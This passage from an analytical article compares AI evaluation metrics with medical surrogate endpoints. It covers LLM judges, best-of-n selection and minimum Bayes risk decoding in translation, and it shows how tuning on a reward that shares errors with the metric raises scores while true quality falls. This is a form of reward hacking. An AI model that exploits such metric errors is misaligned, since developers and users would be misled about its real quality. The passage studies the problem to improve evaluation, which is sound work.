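Even at 0.9, which is close to the ovarian cancer result, the metric settles fewer than half of the decisions. (These figures assume that the team knows the averages and variances exactly. Once it starts using the rule, it also needs to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would have shipped, or it will not notice if the relationship breaks down.)

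Schultzberg tried the procedure on 183 headline changes in public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The metric was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise was not the main problem, since about 93% of the observed variance in the metric effects and 74% in the outcome effects was real. The threshold for shipping was 134 points, but the metric could change by at most 100, so no headline change qualified to ship.

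This is weak evidence about metrics in general, because the judge rated clarity, and a clear headline can give readers less reason to click. It does show the rule failing safely when the metric measures the wrong thing. Failure is harder to spot when the metric is related to the reward, because the metric may have predicted past gains well.

### A judge that is less accurate on one system

The only measurement error considered so far is sampling noise, which shrinks as the test set grows. A judge that is less accurate on the tuned model's outputs, as in the earlier examples, adds a systematic error that a larger test set does not reduce.

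Suppose each output is either good or bad. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad outputs it fails. If a share p of a system's outputs is good, the judge passes Se·p + (1−Sp)(1−p) of them. Let 0 stand for the base model and 1 for the tuned model. Subtracting the base model's pass rate from the tuned model's gives Schultzberg's formula:

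$$\Delta M = (Se_0+Sp_0-1)\,\Delta Y + (Se_1-Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1-Sp_0)(1-p_1)$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, only the first term remains. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured change would be 85% of the true change. This shrinks all effects by the same factor, so the trial-level R² stays the same.

A judge that shares errors with the reward is likely to pass more of the tuned model's bad outputs, which changes the last term. Suppose tuning lowers the true share of good outputs from 61% to 60%, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 on the tuned model's outputs instead of 0.95. Then

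$$\Delta M = 0.85\times(-0.01) + 0.05\times 0.40 = +0.0115$$

The judge's score rises by 1.15 points when quality has fallen by 1 point. If the drop in specificity and the final quality stayed the same, any true loss smaller than about 2.4 points would look like a gain. More data would only make the false rise more convincing. With about 14,000 independent outputs from each model, it would be about twice its standard error.

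If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy shifted by at most five points in either direction, Schultzberg's bounds put the true change anywhere from −4.5 to +7.2 points. Human ratings of both models' outputs can narrow this range by measuring the judge's accuracy on each. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop in the judge's specificity, evaluators would need to rate roughly 1,100 outputs from each model, enough to include about 430 bad ones. Detecting the one-point fall in quality from human ratings alone would take about 37,500 rated outputs from each.

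### Changes that optimized a relative of the metric

Using past changes to judge whether a metric gain predicts a real gain always assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones and has the same relationship between metric and outcome. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. Tuning an AI model on a reward that shares a learned model with the metric violates this assumption.

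In the Gaussian model, a change unrelated to the metric's errors raises the metric and quality equally. Cleaner training data might be such a change. A record made up of these changes would be perfect, with a slope of 1 and a trial-level R² of 1. If the developer then tunes on a reward whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the metric's, the record predicts a quality gain of 1.8, the rise in the metric calculated earlier, but the true gain is 1.0. With the noisier reward, the metric rises by 2.6 for the same true gain.

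The record was accurate about the changes it contained, but none of those changes had increased the metric's errors. A record built on other changes therefore does not cover models tuned on a reward related to the metric, however long the record is or however high its R². Daniels and Hughes gave a similar warning about CD4 counts. Nearly all their trials tested one family of drugs, and they noted that the association could disappear with other drugs that caused harm the count did not reflect.

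Even within this class, one reward's record may not apply to another. The two rewards in the example have different slopes, 0.56 and 0.38 points of quality per point on the metric. The relationship can also change with the strength of optimization. In the earlier example with three possible outputs, best-of-4 selection raised the metric by 0.05 and quality by 0.10. Best-of-16 raised the metric by 0.09 and quality by 0.02, and best-of-64 raised the metric by 0.16 but lowered quality by 0.21. The trial-level R² across these three changes is 0.99 because the points lie almost on a straight line, but that line slopes downward. A report that gives a trial-level R² should therefore also give the slope.

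The definition of the class should also specify the prompts. Margueritte and colleagues note that average effects do not generally carry over from one population to another. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of portraits and complex scenes, the metric rose by 1.0 while quality fell by 0.5. If 90% of the prompts ask for complex scenes instead, both fall, the metric by 0.6 and quality by 0.9.

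Few developers could collect enough past changes to keep a separate record for each related reward. Schultzberg simulated the shipping rule with a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes that bring no benefit. The rule exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated records with 100 past changes, and still did in 6% of those with 400. In preference tuning, each past change would be a separately tuned model with its own human evaluation. A developer with five such models will usually do better to have people rate a sixth than to predict its quality from the other five.

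Combining all past changes into one large record is tempting, but it can create a relationship that does not exist. Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common classes. In one, changes lower both the metric and the outcome by 3 points on average. In the other, they raise both by 3. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the R² is zero. In the combined record, the gap between the class averages adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9:

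$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{9^2}{(1+9)(1+9)} = 0.81$$

The first class might be switches to a cheaper model and the second upgrades to a larger one. The metric distinguishes upgrades from downgrades, which the team could already do, but it doesn't help the team choose between two upgrades.

A simulation with less extreme numbers had one class of changes that resembled prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and one that resembled model swaps, with an R² of 0.02. Pooling the two classes gave an R² of 0.27. At a 5% limit, the pooled rule shipped about a tenth of the model swaps, and 10.6% of those shipped brought no benefit. A rule based on model swaps alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test.

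Schultzberg considers validating a benchmark across very different models the extreme case of this mistake. PickScore's agreement with users' choices across 45 generator configurations is this kind of validation.

The problem is worse if nobody recorded which changes belong to which class. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group for which the metric predicted real gains poorly. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, yet 26% of the shipped changes brought no benefit, against a limit of 10%. Such a group could go unnoticed in a development log that omits which reward each model was tuned on.

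### Overall agreement and choices within a prompt

Pooling results across prompts can also inflate a metric's correlation with quality when it scores single outputs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge of four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The reference was a stored quality score for each response, which is a stand-in for true quality. Across all the responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47. The correlation fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

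The difference arises because some prompts get better responses than others, and a judge's scores can correlate with the reference scores just because the judge recognizes those prompts. About three-quarters of the variance in the judge's scores, and four-fifths of the variance in the reference scores, was between prompts. GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

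Easy comparisons inflate agreement further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses. Landesberg also tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and all five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
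|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Converting a judge's scores into expected quality does not help it choose between responses if higher scores always convert to higher values, because the responses stay in the same order. In Landesberg's tests, such a conversion improved the overall correlation by 23% on average but barely changed the captured gain.

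Asking the judge to compare two responses directly sometimes worked much better than having it score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%, mostly because it produced few ties. But in smaller tests with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring with both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.

These results matter most when the judge serves as the reward, because best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. When the judge is instead a metric for average gain, the base and tuned models answer the same prompts, so prompt difficulty cancels when evaluators subtract one average from the other, and the judge's ability to recognize difficulty does not improve the measurement. Random mistakes within prompts also average out over thousands of prompts. A judge that is poor at picking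 the best response can therefore still measure an average gain well, provided that it does not favor one model's outputs.

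## Medical surrogates that failed, and some that held

Many medical treatments have improved a surrogate but did nothing for patients, or harmed them. In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave four reasons why this happens, and DeMets later illustrated them with trials in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. The surrogate may not be part of the process by which the disease causes harm. The disease may cause harm in several ways, and the treatment may change only the one that the surrogate reflects. The surrogate may not reflect how the treatment works. Or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease.

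A surrogate that does not reflect how a treatment works can make a good treatment look weak. In a trial of tight blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes, early counts of damaged vessels in the retina favored ordinary care, but after longer follow-up, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe a similar problem with checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Across 24 trials, the drugs' effects on tumor shrinkage correlated at only 0.57 with their effects on survival, and short-term scans probably miss some of the long-term benefit. The LAION aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so it would also miss a benefit if tuning made images follow their prompts better.

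The better-known failures go in the other direction, with a surrogate that improved and patients who did not.

### Harm by another route

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. According to DeMets and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of patients a year took them for this purpose before anyone had checked whether the drugs prevented deaths.

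The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats reduces deaths. Its researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs and recorded the heartbeat to see whether the drug suppressed them. By March 1989, it had done so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to continue the drug or take a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone the trial compared.

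The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so drugs that suppressed mild rhythm disturbances apparently made fatal ones more common. Other heart problems caused 17 deaths on the drugs, mostly after new heart attacks or from heart failure, compared with 5 on placebo.

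Fainting, nonfatal heart attacks and new heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no sign of the extra deaths, which the researchers could not explain. In the first two weeks of treatment with the third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

Torcetrapib failed in a similar way. People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes the main trial, in which 7,533 high-risk patients took torcetrapib with a statin and 7,534 took the statin with a placebo. After a year, HDL had risen 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the harmful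 kind, had fallen 25%.

The researchers stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, even though both changes had looked like good news. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports that 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on placebo. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, affected 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of those on placebo.

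Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, pointed out that among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose more had fewer cardiovascular events. The drug still harmed treated patients as a group, which makes the trial a real example of the surrogate paradox.

Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that increases blood pressure. Rader thought this side effect probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths, but could not say why more patients on torcetrapib died of cancer (24 against 14) or infection (9 against 0). Later drugs that block CETP with little or no effect on blood pressure did not increase cardiovascular events, which supports the view that the harm came from torcetrapib itself rather than from blocking CETP.

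The corresponding fault in a metric is failing to measure something that tuning makes worse, as with the generator whose composition improved while its text became garbled. A metric can have this fault even if it shares nothing with the reward.

### A surrogate that improves without what it stood for

Dense bones usually break less easily, so a drug that makes bones denser should prevent fractures. In a four-year trial published in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures took calcium with either sodium fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% at the top of the thigh bone.

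The women on fluoride nonetheless had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo. Fluoride had added mineral to the spongy bone inside the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, which is mostly hard outer bone. The researchers concluded that fluoride made the skeleton more fragile. A review of the trials, *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), also found denser spines without fewer spinal fractures, along with more fractures elsewhere at higher doses.

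Bone density can be a useful surrogate. In a three-year trial of 2,027 women, alendronate, a drug that slows the breakdown of bone, raised spinal density by only about 6% relative to placebo, yet 8% of the women who took it had new spinal fractures, compared with 15% of those who did not. Density predicts strength when the bone has a normal structure. An X-ray scan measures the amount of mineral but gives little information about whether the mineral forms sound bone, so fluoride could raise the reading without the usual gain in strength.

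HDL seems to have had this weakness too, apart from torcetrapib's side effects. Armitage and colleagues reviewed four drugs that block CETP, each tested in more than 12,000 patients:

| Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Change in major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | About 25% | 4% more (not significant) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 132% | 1% more (not significant) |
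| Anacetrapib | About 30,000 | About 100% | 9% fewer |

The size of the HDL rise does not predict the result. Evacetrapib raised HDL the most and had no detectable benefit. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, argue that any benefit from these drugs comes from lowering LDL. Anacetrapib's benefit was about what statin trials would predict from its effect on harmful cholesterol, and dalcetrapib, which did not lower LDL, had no benefit. (One of their affiliations is a company developing a newer drug of this type to lower LDL.)

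Evacetrapib lowered LDL by a reported 37% but did not clearly reduce events, which makes it look like a counterexample. Armitage and colleagues think that the true LDL reduction was nearer 19% and that the trial was short, so they would have expected only about 9% fewer events. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, the trial report by Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, gives a confidence interval from 9% fewer events to 11% more, which only just includes that figure.

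A reward or metric has a similar fault when it has learned a feature that accompanied quality in its training data but didn't cause it. For example, a reward model can keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length stops helping.

### Drugs that act on the measurement

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer. Radiologists make it visible on a scan by injecting a contrast agent, which leaks out of the tumor's abnormal blood vessels and makes the area bright. Tumors release a protein called VEGF that makes these vessels grow and leak. The drug bevacizumab blocks VEGF, so less contrast agent escapes and the bright area shrinks whether or not any cancer cells have died, an effect doctors call a pseudoresponse.

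*In silico analysis suggests differential response to bevacizumab and radiation combination therapy* describes marked improvement on scans, often followed by the cancer returning in a very diffuse form. Two large trials then added bevacizumab or a placebo to standard treatment for newly diagnosed patients. Progression-free survival is the time until the tumor grows or the patient dies, and overall survival is the time until death. The table gives medians in months, with bevacizumab first.

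| Trial | Patients | Progression-free survival | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTOG 0825 | 637 | 10.7 vs 7.3 | 15.7 vs 16.1 |
| AVAglio | 921 | 10.6 vs 6.2 | 16.8 vs 16.7 |

*Progression-Free but No Overall Survival Benefit for Adult Patients with Bevacizumab Therapy* combined six trials and found the same pattern. At any given time, patients on bevacizumab had a 33% lower risk of progression, but their risk of death was the same as in the control groups.

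Reduced leakage may not be the only explanation. *A Randomized Trial of Bevacizumab for Newly Diagnosed Glioblastoma* (Gilbert, Dignam and colleagues, 2014) reports on RTOG 0825, in which patients could switch to bevacizumab once their cancer progressed. Of 178 placebo patients who had progressed and learned which treatment they were on, 86 then started the drug. If it helped them live longer, the comparison would understate its benefit.

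Gilbert and colleagues also compared symptoms, quality of life and mental function among patients whose cancer had not progressed by the trial's definition. Those on bevacizumab got worse more often. All the patients compared had the same status on the surrogate, so this resembles a failure of Prentice's criterion. Hidden tumor growth or side effects of the drug could explain the difference. In AVAglio, by contrast, patients on bevacizumab maintained their quality of life for longer and needed fewer steroids. Leaking vessels also cause swelling in the brain, so reducing the leakage can help patients even if it does not slow the cancer.

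Doctors use the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by prostate cells, to decide whom to test for prostate cancer. Finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates, roughly halves this level, even in men without cancer, because it blocks the production of a hormone that stimulates prostate cells to make PSA. If a doctor orders a biopsy only when PSA is above 4, a man with cancer whose level would have been 6 without the drug has a level of 3, and the doctor may miss the cancer.

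Researchers in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which enrolled 18,882 men, knew that finasteride halves PSA, so they doubled the readings of men on the drug. They later multiplied them by 2.3 because the drug's effect had grown. They also planned to offer every man a biopsy after seven years, whatever his PSA. Among men with a final result, 18.4% of the finasteride group had prostate cancer, compared with 24.4% of the placebo group. The drug seemed to prevent about a quarter of cancers, a much smaller benefit than one might expect from the halving of PSA.

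The biopsies were also an imperfect outcome measure. They found aggressive-looking cancers in 6.4% of men on finasteride and 5.1% of men on placebo. Later analyses attributed much of this difference to finasteride shrinking the prostate, which makes a biopsy needle more likely to hit a tumor. The feared increase in deaths did not appear. After many more years of follow-up, 42 men in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group had died of prostate cancer.

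Drugs that directly change a measurement are the closest medical match to a reward and a metric built on one backbone. Bevacizumab is an especially good match because it was tested on one surrogate and then another. According to The ASCO Post's *Bevacizumab Added to Radiation and Chemotherapy Improved Progression-Free Survival*, US approval for recurrent glioblastoma rested on the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank on scans. Later trials measured progression-free survival. The two endpoints are defined differently, but both depend heavily on scans with the same contrast agent, so a drug that reduces leakage of that agent can improve both. Similarly, an image that exploits an error in CLIP can score well on both PickScore and HPS v2.

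The two cases differ in how the error arises. Bevacizumab's developers wanted to cut off the tumor's blood supply, and the drug's effect on the contrast agent followed from that mechanism. Preference tuning instead makes many small changes to a model in the direction that raises its score, as if a drug had been developed by repeatedly altering a molecule to make scans look better. It can therefore find errors in the reward that nobody has noticed, and a tuned generator may exploit them much more thoroughly than a drug distorts a scan.

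Medical errors of this kind are also easier to correct. Finasteride lowers PSA by a fairly predictable amount, and radiologists can look for tumor growth on images that do not depend on contrast agent. In preference tuning, the corresponding fault is the error that the reward and metric share. A developer who corrects a reward that favors saturated colors has no assurance that the next round of tuning won't exploit another error. The correction may also stop working as tuning continues, as doubling PSA readings to offset finasteride did after a few years.

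### Viral load and blood pressure

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, is one of the most successful surrogates. In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered pooled data from trials with more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell further on treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die, across different drug combinations and stages of the disease.

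A trial of 1,156 patients published the same year compared two older drugs with the same two plus indinavir, which blocks a different viral enzyme. The three-drug combination suppressed the virus much better, and 6% of the patients who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. The FDA later accepted viral load as the main endpoint for approving HIV drugs, including newer ones that work in other ways.

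Viral load had a stronger biological basis than HDL, since the virus causes the disease and all of these drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. The statistical evidence was less complete. Most of the pooled data compared patients with one another. A separate analysis of 16 trials, all of one drug family, found that two treatment comparisons with similar effects on viral load and CD4 count could differ in their effects on AIDS and death. Viral load also does not measure side effects. Stavudine suppressed the virus well but caused nerve damage and a disfiguring loss of fat from the face and limbs.

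The CD4 count, the HIV surrogate that Daniels and Hughes studied, has a weaker record. DeMets describes a trial of 467 patients in which didanosine raised the count by 20 cells more than zalcitabine after two months. Yet 100 patients on didanosine died, compared with 88 on zalcitabine. Daniels and Hughes would not have counted this as a failed prediction, because they expected no benefit from a gain of less than 30 to 40 cells.

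Interleukin-2 was a harder test. It raises the CD4 count by making immune cells multiply, without attacking the virus. Two trials published in 2009 added it to standard HIV drugs in about 5,800 patients. Over seven to eight years, the average count was 53 cells higher in one trial and 159 cells higher in the other. At the rate that Daniels and Hughes found, these gains predict a 38% and a 76% lower rate of AIDS or death:

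$$1-e^{-0.009\times 53}\approx 0.38, \qquad 1-e^{-0.009\times 159}\approx 0.76$$

The observed rates of serious AIDS-related illness or death were only 9% and 6% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The prediction goes well beyond the original data, because the patients and their other treatments had changed and 159 cells is an unusually large effect. But trials of this size should have detected even a much smaller benefit. Daniels and Hughes had warned that the relationship might not hold for other kinds of drug, as happened here.

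Blood pressure has support from many more trials. DeMets and colleagues name it as an example of a properly validated surrogate for trials of blood-pressure drugs. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with 613,815 participants. For each reduction of 10 mm Hg in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), major cardiovascular events fell by 20%, strokes by 27% and deaths by 13%. The trials covered five main families of drugs, some of which remove salt and water from the body, some slow the heart, and others relax blood vessels in different ways. An error peculiar to one mechanism could not easily have produced the same pattern in all of them.

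Even so, blood pressure can mislead about a particular drug. A large American trial compared doxazosin with an older diuretic, chlorthalidone, in about 24,000 patients. Systolic pressure was about 3 mm Hg higher on doxazosin. In the combined trials, heart failure fell by 28% for each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure, so this difference should have increased heart failure by about 10%. Heart failure was twice as common on doxazosin, and the researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the trial in 2000.

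Blood pressure also accounts for only part of the harm from torcetrapib. Systolic pressure rose by 4.5 mm Hg more with torcetrapib than with placebo, which by the same method predicts about 11% more major cardiovascular events. The actual increase was 25%, even though the drug also lowered LDL. The American College of Cardiology reports that patients on torcetrapib whose pressure rose least had a higher death rate than the rest, 1.5% against 0.9%, although the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

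DeMets and colleagues conclude that researchers must validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug, and that even another drug in the same class may behave differently. For a generator, the equivalent of the blood-pressure evidence would be evidence that a metric had predicted human ratings for models improved in many different ways. That metric could still fail on the first model tuned with a related reward, as the CD4 count failed with interleukin-2, or miss a particular harm, as blood pressure did with doxazosin.

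### Trials after approval

Regulators often accept surrogates before researchers have fully validated them. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association* reports that 55 of the 83 US cancer drug approvals between 2009 and 2014 relied on at least one surrogate. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that full validation requires evidence from clinical trials, which may take longer than patients with a fatal disease can wait.

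US law therefore has two standards for surrogates. A drug can get regular approval on a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure or HIV viral load. For a serious disease with few good treatments, the FDA can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it with due diligence. Some companies took many years to finish these trials, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a trial be under way before approval, made companies report on progress about every six months, and simplified withdrawal. The European Union similarly grants conditional approvals, which companies must renew every year.

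In cancer, confirmatory trials have supported the surrogate less than half the time. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were awaiting a decision. The other 26 did not all fail, because some trials were unfinished and others had measured a different surrogate without showing an effect on survival.

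A confirmatory trial can use the same surrogate that led to the original approval. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) examined 93 cancer drug uses approved up to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them. For another 19, the trials had shown improvement on the same surrogate. This is like tuning a generator on PickScore and then confirming the gain with PickScore on new prompts.

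The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had delayed progression by more than five months in one trial. Later trials found much shorter delays and no survival benefit, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011.

The FDA granted bevacizumab accelerated approval for recurrent glioblastoma in 2009. *Blocking Tumoral Angiogenesis VEGF/VEGFR Pathway* recounts that the approval was based on a study of 167 patients, all of whom took bevacizumab, and that European regulators did not approve this use. A randomized trial of 437 patients later compared bevacizumab plus lomustine, an older drug, with lomustine alone. Median progression-free survival was 4.2 months with bevacizumab and 1.5 months without it. Median overall survival was 9.1 and 8.6 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to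 a regular one in December 2017.

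## Translations selected by one metric and scored by another

In machine translation, researchers can choose translations with one metric, score them with several others, and ask people to rate the same translations. The translation model never changes, so differences in the scores come only from how the researchers chose its outputs.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Older translation metrics measure overlap with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. chrF, for example, counts the short runs of characters that a translation shares with the reference. Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. The main families are COMET and MetricX, and both include quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without a reference. Some of these metrics are built on the same pretrained model. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models,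 lists XLM-RoBERTa-large as the backbone of both COMET22 and CometKiwi22.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a metric to choose among a model's own translations, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) explain in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. The model first produces many different translations of a text by random sampling. The metric then scores each candidate against each of the others, treating the other one as if it were the human reference. The candidate with the best average wins:

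$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} u(x,h,s)$$

Here C is the set of candidates, x is the source text, and u is the metric's score for candidate h with s as the reference. Suppose there are three candidates, h₁, h₂ and h₃. h₁ and h₂ score 0.8 against each other, h₂ and h₃ score 0.7, and h₁ and h₃ score 0.4. If we leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.60 for h₁, 0.75 for h₂ and 0.55 for h₃, so h₂ is selected.

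The method favors translations that resemble many of the others, so it can select one with a mistake that recurs across the samples. Alternatively, a quality estimation metric can be used to score each candidate directly, without comparing it to the others, which is ordinary best-of-n selection. In both cases, the reward R is the metric used to select translations, and M is a metric used to score the selected translations afterwards.

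Amrhein and Sennrich used the method to look for weaknesses in COMET. They drew 100 translations per sentence between German and English and used different metrics to select among them. One translation selected with COMET said a musician left a band in 1980, although the source gave the year as 1970. The share of wrong numbers was 4.6% in translations selected with chrF++, a variant of chrF, and 7.2% and 16.6% in those selected with two versions of COMET. Retraining COMET on artificial examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

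COMET gave wrong numbers too little weight compared with other differences between candidate translations. It had seemed to handle numbers well in an earlier validation test, where it mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers, but real candidates differ in many ways at once.

### Switching to another neural metric

Selection exploits a metric's weaknesses, so researchers knew not to report scores from the metric used for selection. Some assumed that any other metric would be safe. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, produce 128 translations of each text in 14 language pairs. They then selected translations with each of 17 metrics, three of which cover only African or Indian languages. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model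 always outputs the most probable next word or word fragment.

The table shows average scores for some of the selectors. Lower is better for MetricX-QE, the quality estimation version of MetricX, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Selected by | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 1.16 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
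| MetricX | 0.56 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.35 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.87 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.94 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.02 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.13 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

XCOMET-XXL scores rose by 7.6 points when translations were selected with XCOMET-XXL, 4.3 with CometKiwi23-XXL (from the same family), 3.2 with MetricX, and only 0.3 with chrF. These figures alone do not show that the metrics share errors, since the neural metrics might agree because they correctly identify better translations.

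Kovacs and colleagues therefore collected human ratings for 400 segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. Raters marked each error and its severity, which gave every translation a score from 0 (no errors) to 25.

Selecting translations with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. Raters judged the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones in four cases: MetricX for Chinese to English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English to Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for English to Swahili. Other neural metrics had scored these same selections significantly higher than the greedy translations.

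The selected translations often read well but were less accurate. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, selecting with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one text, a customer asks whether an item has shipped, and the seller answers that it has not yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. Each metric scored that translation above the greedy one, which was accurate.

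A metric's family did not fully predict whether it would make this mistake. MetricX-QE, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 are each related to one of the two metrics that chose the mistranslation, but all three scored it below the greedy version. On average, when MetricX selected the translations, scores on six other neural metrics improved, but scores on COMET22 and BLEURT, an older neural metric, fell slightly. A developer who checked only XCOMET-XXL would have seen a clear gain and missed these declines.

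Combining metrics helped. The best ensemble ranked the 128 candidates separately by several metrics, including word-overlap ones, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in the greedy translations, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics overrate different kinds of bad translation, so a candidate that one metric overrates tends to rank lower on the others.

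### What the fall in chrF means

Selecting with MetricX lowered chrF by almost seven points. That drop could reflect a problem that didn't show up in the neural metrics, but chrF also falls when a translation expresses the right meaning in different words from the reference. In all six language pairs, raters found fewer errors in the greedy translations than in the human references, so moving away from the reference need not make a translation worse.

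chrF also agreed poorly with the raters about individual translations. For Chinese to English, its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.04, compared with 0.28 for XCOMET-XXL. (Both figures come from translations that metrics had already selected, so they may not hold for ordinary samples.) The neural metrics exaggerated the benefit of selection, while chrF penalized translations for different wording as well as for errors. When the two kinds of metric disagree, a developer has a good reason to collect human ratings, but cannot tell from the scores which is right.

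### Limits of the experiment

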